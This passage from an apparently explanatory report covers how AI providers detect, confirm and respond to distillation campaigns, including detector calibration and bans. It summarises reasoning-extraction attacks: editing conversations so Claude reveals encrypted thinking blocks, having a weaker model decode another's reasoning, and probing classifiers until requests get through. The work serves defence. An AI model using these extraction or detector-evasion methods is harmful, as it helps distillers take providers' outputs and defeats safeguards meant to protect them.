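A provider can keep up with such changes by recalculating the threshold from recent weeks. It can also compare each past week with the traffic just before it, as it will with the current week. The table shows each approach's false alarm rate over eight later weeks, against a target of 5% of windows.

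| How Khilar set the threshold | Windows of 100 accounts | Windows of 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| From the four preceding weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| From the four preceding weeks, each compared with the traffic before it | 3.4% | 28.7% |

Setting thresholds from recent weeks kept false alarms near the target rate for small windows but not for large ones. Khilar later found one score that stayed close to its target even when a window held all of a week's active accounts. This score compares a group's concentration on a broad topic with its share of near-copies. It gave false alarms in 0.7% of windows against a target of 1%, while the other detectors in that comparison ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%.

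The past weeks also have to be kept whole, to preserve groups of accounts that send similar requests. A common shortcut in statistics is to create an artificial "normal" week by shuffling requests among accounts or by drawing individual accounts at random from the records. If 30 students spend a week asking about the same homework, shuffling scatters their questions over hundreds of accounts, and random drawing picks up only one or two of the students at a time. Because neither method reproduces the class as a group, the threshold comes out too low and the next real class sets off the alarm.

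Khilar measured this effect with simulated users of an image classifier, some of whom shared interests and followed trends. When the baseline came from individually drawn accounts, a test for coordinated groups raised false alarms in 31% of harmless windows, and a test of the whole traffic raised them in every harmless window. When the baseline came from whole past windows, the combined tests raised false alarms in 0.6% of harmless windows.

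### How many weeks a test needs

In the development weeks, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 harmless windows. This is weaker evidence of a very low false-alarm rate than it would be if the windows were independent. Khilar drew them from only 24 weeks, 40 from each, and windows from the same week share many of the same users and events. An exam that makes one window look suspicious probably affects many others from that week.

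It is safer to count weeks. If the true chance of a false alarm in a week is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 24 independent weeks is (1 − p)^24. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The real rate could therefore be as high as about 12%. Treating all 960 windows as independent would give an upper limit of 0.3%.

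By the same calculation, a provider would need 299 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years, to show that its weekly false-alarm rate was below 1%. Its traffic would change greatly in that time, so any claim of a 1% weekly rate depends partly on assumptions about how similar future weeks will be to past ones.

Tests on the untouched weeks confirmed that false alarms come in clusters. With the main encoder, the three main versions of the detector flagged 1.8 to 1.9% of harmless windows, all in two or three of the 17 weeks. Khilar advises providers to expect false alarms at about twice the intended rate, though this estimate is based on very few bad weeks.

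### When a campaign becomes part of the baseline

A baseline built from recent weeks adjusts to ordinary changes in traffic, but it also comes to include traffic from slowly growing campaigns. Khilar tested this with a campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks before the test and then ran at full volume.

| Version of the detector | Campaign starts suddenly | Campaign grows over eight weeks |
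|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 80% | 2% |
| Hollowed selection | 98% | 32% |
| Up to 20 groups scored | 89% | 0% |

A long history does little to protect the threshold from a past campaign that went unnoticed. Suppose a provider has 30 past weeks with 40 windows each, or 1,200 windows. A threshold for 1% false alarms is roughly the 12th-highest score. If the campaign produced the highest scores in all 40 windows of a single week, that week determines the threshold, and the campaign has to exceed most of its own earlier scores to trigger an alarm.

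Attack queries can also contaminate the reference traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested references containing up to 10% attack queries. With 10% attack queries in the reference, the MMD test flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of the windows that also contained 10% attack queries. A sudden rise in false alarms can therefore indicate that the provider has been serving a distillation campaign for some time.

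Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of an older baseline beside the current one. In the development weeks, using an old baseline raised detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2% of windows because ordinary traffic had changed. Khilar also tried to detect slow growth directly, from the widening gap between scores against an old baseline and a recent one, but this caught only 3% of such campaigns. Khilar calls slow growth the most serious threat to every detector in the study, and nobody has published a good solution. If the provider later discovers the campaign by other means, it can at least remove the campaign's accounts from its records and recalculate the threshold.

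### Campaigns among many more accounts

In Khilar's main tests, the 50 campaign accounts made up 14 to 50% of each window. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. Khilar tested shares between these by keeping the campaign fixed and adding ordinary accounts. The table gives detection rates with thresholds chosen in hindsight to produce 1% false alarms per window, so these rates are higher than a provider could expect.

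| Accounts | Campaign share | Original selection | Up to 20 groups scored | Up to 20 groups, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The original detector failed because it picked the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the true list of campaign accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size. Scoring more groups helps because the campaign is usually among the top few groups even when it isn't ranked first.

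That advantage depends on setting thresholds with hindsight. With thresholds that a provider could have set at the time, the version that scores up to 20 groups had a false alarm rate of at best 5% per window in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts. In those populations, it caught 53 to 100% of plain campaigns but only 3 to 10% of padded ones. Khilar found no detector that was both properly calibrated and powerful when campaign accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total. A share of 0.05% is a tenth of the smallest share in the table.

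The high detection rates from small windows therefore don't apply to a provider that searches all its accounts at once. They may still be a fair guide if the provider first narrows the search, for example to a few hundred accounts that share a payment link.

### Customers who run benchmarks

A detector with a low false-alarm rate in past weeks can still often flag harmless customers of a type that was rare in those weeks. For example, harmless groups working through the GSM8K test questions set off Khilar's original detector in 79 to 80% of weeks. In the untouched weeks, hollowed selection flagged such a group every time when the group used ten accounts and 34% of the time when it used three.

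How often a benchmark sets off the detector depends heavily on its subject. Groups that ran MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, set off the original detector in only 2 to 7% of weeks, because requests from a broad test set look more like those of the general public.

WildChat users are mostly people typing into a chatbot, but a company that sells API access may have customers who run benchmarks every day. If a group like Khilar's were active in half of all weeks, a threshold set on WildChat would produce false alarms in about 40% of weeks. The provider could recalibrate on its own traffic, which would raise the threshold until most of these groups no longer triggered an alarm. Maths campaigns of similar strength would then go undetected too.

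### Timing thresholds on heavy traffic

Timing detectors also need thresholds set for the traffic they monitor. Khilar's test for keys used in a fixed order measures how many standard deviations a pattern is above what chance would produce. An alarm level of 6 worked well in simulation and on light traffic, where harmless groups almost never reached it. On the Chutes log, Khilar set the thresholds so that this test and the successor test would together flag at most 1% of random groups of heavy users. They flagged none in one test hour and 4% in the other.

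The 56-account relay explains part of the excess but probably not all of it, since 4 of the 97 groups containing only one or two of its accounts also triggered an alarm. In that hour, 1% of the heavy-user groups scored above 6.7 on the fixed-order test. For light users in the same hour, and for both light and heavy users in the other hour, the top 1% began between 2.8 and 3.4. A single threshold would be too strict for some customers and too loose for others, so a provider should use its own past traffic to set separate thresholds for light and heavy users.

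### Questions to ask about a detection claim

Attackers can also change their behaviour in response to a detector. In Khilar's development weeks, a campaign that used knowledge of the detector's score to arrange its maths problems reduced detection from 80% to 31% without adding any ordinary requests. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of defence, which alters the model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. It finds that whether the defence is judged effective depends on assumptions about how many queries the attacker can send, how much data it has and how it can use the API.

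Five questions help in judging any published detection rate:

- What is the unit? A false-alarm rate of 0.1% could refer to requests, accounts, groups or weeks.
- What period does the test cover, and how many separate weeks does it include?
- What traffic did the testers use, and what share of it belonged to the campaign? The MMD test flagged 0.3% of harmless windows drawn from standard datasets, but 11.6% of windows from real weeks of chat.
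- Whose labels decided which accounts were guilty, and did an earlier version of the same detector help to produce them?
- What happened to the detection rate after attackers adapted?

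## What to do after an alarm

According to The Tribune, the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI began at a low volume on 1 July and jumped on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. Each user sent about four requests on average over the two days, far too few for a volume limit to catch. OpenAI then searched for related prompts, found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. If it had banned only the users behind the first spike, about 11,000 others would have kept their accounts.

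After an alarm, a provider has to confirm it, find the rest of the accounts, work out who controls them, choose a response, and watch where the traffic goes next.

### From an alarm to a decision

To confirm an alarm, the provider needs a different kind of evidence from what raised it. A customer running a maths benchmark can set off a content detector, and a second content test would probably make the same mistake. Payment records might show that the flagged accounts belong to a registered software company, or that they share a card with a network the provider has already banned.

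Suppose one content alarm in ten comes from a real campaign, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a link to a banned network is 20 times as common among campaigns as among harmless groups, finding such a link raises the odds to 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%.

Whether 69% is enough depends on the response. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a campaign, *b* the benefit of acting if it does, and *h* the harm of acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when

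p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (h + b)

If banning an honest customer is nine times as bad as leaving a campaign account open for another day, the provider should be at least 90% sure before it bans anyone. If checking an honest customer's identity does a quarter as much harm as checking a real campaign account does good, the provider needs to be only 20% sure before it checks. At 69%, it would check identities and keep investigating. Nobody can measure *b* and *h* exactly, but a provider that uses one threshold for every response will either ban too readily or check too rarely.

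The provider then looks for other accounts whose content, timing or records resemble those of the confirmed accounts. It is best to do this before banning anyone, because banned accounts stop producing evidence and bans alert the operator. But the operator keeps collecting answers in the meantime. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, so two more hours of investigation would have let it collect about 250,000 more answers. A temporary cap on requests from the known accounts would reduce that loss while leaving them active enough to study.

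The provider can continue attribution after closing the accounts if it keeps the logs. The sign-up records may be the most useful of these in a lawsuit. The legal research group LawAI considers a trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current US law, and warns against treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft. It thinks the more serious question is whether the distillers used false identities or otherwise got around access limits, which could support a civil or criminal claim under computer fraud law.

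### Banning accounts and banning networks

Suppose a proxy operator runs 5,000 accounts and can replace each one for $10, about the lowest advertised price for help with Claude's identity checks. If the provider bans 100 accounts a day, the operator spends $1,000 a day replacing them and loses almost no capacity. If the provider bans all 5,000 in the same hour, the operator needs $50,000 and, more importantly, 5,000 new accounts at once. Gradual bans also help the operator learn which accounts attract attention.

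Even banning a whole pool of accounts can fail. When Anthropic closed the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, which Alibaba either had ready or could quickly buy access to. To stop such a campaign, the provider has to find traits that belong to the distiller rather than the account supplier. The second pool may have had different payment cards and addresses, but Anthropic could have followed the campaign from one pool to the other by searching for the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests.

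MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, without being forced to switch. A provider watching only the older model might have mistaken the drop in traffic for a successful ban. Providers therefore need to track a campaign's total volume across all their models and routes, ideally for several weeks.

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success because operators can replace the accounts they lose. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and that the pace of such activity rose significantly over the summer. Ten thousand bans in a week could mean that OpenAI removed 10,000 accounts that would otherwise have stayed open, or that operators kept about 1,400 accounts running and replaced each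 one every day.

Fast bans raise the distiller's costs. At the peak rate for Alibaba's accounts, about 860 requests a day, an account banned after two hours would send about 72. To send 3 million requests a day, a distiller would need nearly 42,000 new accounts every day, which would cost over $400,000 a day at $10 each. The distiller could send more requests from each account in its first two hours, but a volume check would then be more likely to catch the account.

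### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning. They restrict where distillers can use saved reasoning, block requests meant to extract it, and penalise accounts that keep sending them.

The restrictions on saved reasoning apply to thinking blocks, which contain Claude's reasoning in encrypted form. When Claude works on a problem through the API, the customer receives a thinking block, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier work. The customer can't read the block, but Claude can, and distillers found ways to make Claude write out the contents. One way was to edit the conversation that came before the block.

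Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, explains that the API now checks whether a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has chosen that option. Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation among new accounts. The check covers every API account on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Older accounts are still exempt on several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, so an old account could be more valuable to a distiller.

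Banning an account can make the reasoning a distiller has already saved less useful, though the distiller keeps all the ordinary answers. On the latest generation of Fable, Mythos, Sonnet and Haiku models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that block. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move saved transcripts to new accounts after a ban. Its *Preserved thinking* guide for developers adds that the API can also leave out blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

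Anthropic also stops some models from reading the reasoning of others. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. This closes a weakness that affected several companies. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. Researchers gave a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same developer, which wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked.

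The second defence is a two-stage classifier that looks for direct or indirect requests to reveal the reasoning. Using two stages can keep false alarms rare. If the first stage flags 2% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those, together they block only 0.08% of harmless requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that internal and external teams tried to get past the classifiers, and that Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found.

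Accounts that keep trying to distil a model face bans, usage caps and charges. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude produced no answer. One laboratory sent 12,000 trial requests to look for a way past the filters, and the charge makes such searches more expensive.

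These measures also cost Anthropic money. The Tribune reports that the company has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Distillers who pay their bills bring in revenue in the short term, so a provider has some incentive to look for them less thoroughly than it could.

### What the reported fall measures

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That is a reduction of 90 to 99%, a wide range, since distillers would still get ten times as many tokens after a 90% reduction as after a 99% reduction.

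Anthropic measured the fall in extraction on its own platform, so the figure doesn't show whether the distillers gave up or went elsewhere. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if a laboratory switched to a technique Anthropic hadn't discovered, the count would fall while the extraction continued. No outside auditor has checked the figure. Anthropic's testers could try only the attacks they thought of, and Clubic reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

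The figure is weak evidence of how well Anthropic can find hidden campaigns. The check on thinking blocks applies to every account it covers, suspicious or not, so it would reduce extraction even if Anthropic never identified a distiller. The classifier detects extraction requests without information about which accounts belong together. Only the bans depend on finding campaign accounts, and the published total doesn't separate their effect from that of the other measures. The figure also wouldn't include a laboratory that collects ordinary answers to programming questions, although OpenAI's experiment with student models suggested that such answers can be valuable training data.

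The Straits Times and The Tribune both report a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% without saying what it is a percentage of. It is most likely the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, since the classifier judges requests. It doesn't measure how often Anthropic bans innocent customers, because analysts use other evidence for bans.

Anthropic describes the safeguard as roughly as robust as the ones that stop Claude from helping people build bioweapons. A distillation filter could be somewhat less robust and still be useful. A single dangerous answer about a pathogen could do great harm, but a distiller needs a large number of reasoning traces, so blocking 95% of them would be a serious setback.

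OpenAI has published a more direct test of its own protections, in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier prompt. According to OpenAI, the attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKDiario adds that the attacks came from six models and adapted to the system's responses. For reasoning from the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model changed along with the safeguards, so it may account for some of the improvement.

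The average also doesn't show how success is spread across techniques. A success rate of 0.2% could mean that every technique works once in 500 attempts, or that one technique in 500 works every time. In the second case, a distiller would only have to find that technique and repeat it until OpenAI noticed.

Google has published less about its response. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026) says that Google disrupted the campaign it disclosed in February, which tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

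### What each response costs an honest customer

Any response will sometimes affect a customer who isn't distilling. The table compares six responses by what that customer loses and how a distiller can limit the damage to its own operation.

| Response | What an honest customer loses | How a distiller can limit its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Privacy and time, or all access without an accepted document | Paying real people to take the check |
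| Usage cap or slower service | Time, especially when running coding agents | Using more accounts |
| Blocked request | One answer, or a whole task if the program stops | Trying different wording |
| Charge for a blocked request | The price of a request that produced nothing | Using stolen cards or keys |
| Ban | All access, perhaps in the middle of a project | Keeping spare accounts |
| Altered answers | Reliable answers, without knowing it | Testing the quality of the answers |

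Even a small error rate can be noticeable to a customer who sends many requests. If a coding agent sends 200 requests during a task and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them at random, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A simple program might then stop halfway through the task, though a well-written one could rephrase the blocked request and continue.

Errors at that rate would add very little to anyone's bill if they were spread randomly across customers, but they are probably concentrated on those whose work resembles extraction, such as a maths tutoring service that asks for every step of the working. If its standard prompt triggers the classifier, the service could pay for thousands of blocked requests while most customers pay for none. Even when the classifier is right, the charge can fall on the wrong person, because the owner of a stolen API key gets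 the bill.

The check on thinking blocks affects developers who are not under suspicion. Many programs summarise the early part of long conversations, add reminders, or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic says such programs may need changes, and offers new features that do the same jobs without editing earlier messages. A developer can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, but this can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude produces, which the customer pays for. A developer who deletes a password from an earlier message also has to remove all the thinking blocks that follow it.

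A ban is the most damaging of the open responses, but the customer at least knows about it and can appeal. Unless a provider already has strong evidence, it can reduce the harm further by starting with a cap or an identity check and banning only accounts that fail the check.

### Altered answers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers who suspect malicious distillation "subtly alter responses" to make them less useful for training. Anthropic had said in February that it was developing safeguards with a similar purpose and wanted to avoid making the service worse for legitimate customers.

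The main argument for altered answers is that they reveal less to the distiller than a block does. A distiller whose request is blocked knows immediately that a technique has failed and can try another. If the answers keep arriving and look normal, it may spend weeks and a lot of money on data from which its model learns little, or learns mistakes. Even if it suspects the problem, it has to check its whole collection for bad answers. The operator also has no reason to switch to a spare pool of accounts while the answers look normal, which gives the provider more time to investigate.

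The main argument against secretly making answers worse is that an honest customer can't tell it is happening either. A commenter on Hacker News who often asks Claude to reason out loud objected to Anthropic's plan, fearing that Anthropic would deliberately give them worse answers instead of openly blocking their requests. A customer who is blocked can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but one who receives a subtly worse answer may put faulty code into a product or rely on bad advice, with no visible decision to appeal.

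Distillers are also better placed than most customers to notice altered answers, because they already check answer quality. A small business that uses Claude to draft contracts probably has no such checks, so altered answers could fool this innocent customer for longer than they would fool a distiller. Researchers who run benchmarks do check answers, but they are among the customers most likely to trigger a content detector. If the provider secretly altered the answers they received, they might publish scores for the model that were too low.

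Proxy networks make the problem worse because an altered answer may go to a student or programmer who shares an account with a laboratory. These people may have broken the provider's regional rules, but that hardly justifies giving them wrong answers about medicine or security.

The harm depends on what the provider changes. Making the reasoning summary less detailed leaves the final answer correct, while adding errors to the code does not. Anthropic's treatment of thinking blocks is a more honest example to follow. When the API drops a block, Claude has less to work with, but the response lists the dropped blocks. Customers can use the list to find out why the answers have become worse and fix the cause, but distillers can read it too.

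The case against secrecy seems stronger when the provider gives wrong answers, because a provider that is confident enough to sabotage someone's work should usually be confident enough to block it.

### Comparing records between companies

A distiller can use several companies' models so that no one company sees the whole campaign. When Zhipu used Claude to grade another American model's solutions, the same text would have appeared in both companies' logs, as an answer in one and inside a grading request in the other. The companies could have identified the accounts used at both by comparing their records.

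Two AI companies may not need to exchange text to compare their traffic. Each could divide its long answers and requests into short overlapping passages, hash each passage, and compare the hashes with the other company's. Many matches would show that someone was moving one model's answers to the other. Some innocent customers use one model to check another, so a match would be a reason to investigate, not proof of distillation.

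Comparing request times can also show whether a ban stopped a campaign or only moved it to another company. Aggregators may be able to add the real user's network address, which the developer and the cloud company don't have.

Some AI companies already share what they find. OpenAI says it gives other model providers indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or prompt patterns that help identify the same activity elsewhere. After the July campaign, it worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts that reached its models through their services, and shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. OpenAI has not yet given models hosted by its partners the same protections as its own products, so a distiller it blocks might have more success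 through a partner.

The Frontier Model Forum published a description of common distillation methods in February 2026, saying it wanted to help companies develop shared norms without discouraging legitimate uses, including authorised distillation. Protecting legitimate uses matters even more when companies share lists of suspects. If one company wrongly flags a customer and four others copy the decision, the customer could lose access to every leading model. It is safer for companies to share the evidence, how reliable it is and when it expires, and for each company to check its own records.

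Privacy law limits what companies can exchange. In the European Union, an IP address can count as personal data, and cloud companies may have promised customers not to share their prompts with anyone. Hashing only partly protects this data, because anyone who wants to know whether a person is on a list of hashed email addresses can hash that person's address and look for a match. Cryptographic methods called private set intersection are safer because they let two companies find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest.

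Sharing information about suspected distillation raises competition law concerns because the companies involved are rivals. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Exchanging prices or customer lists is much riskier, and so is jointly agreeing to refuse service to a particular company. A suspected distiller often competes with every company sharing information, so a coordinated ban could look like a boycott. Companies reduce that risk if they share only technical indicators and each decides separately whom to ban.
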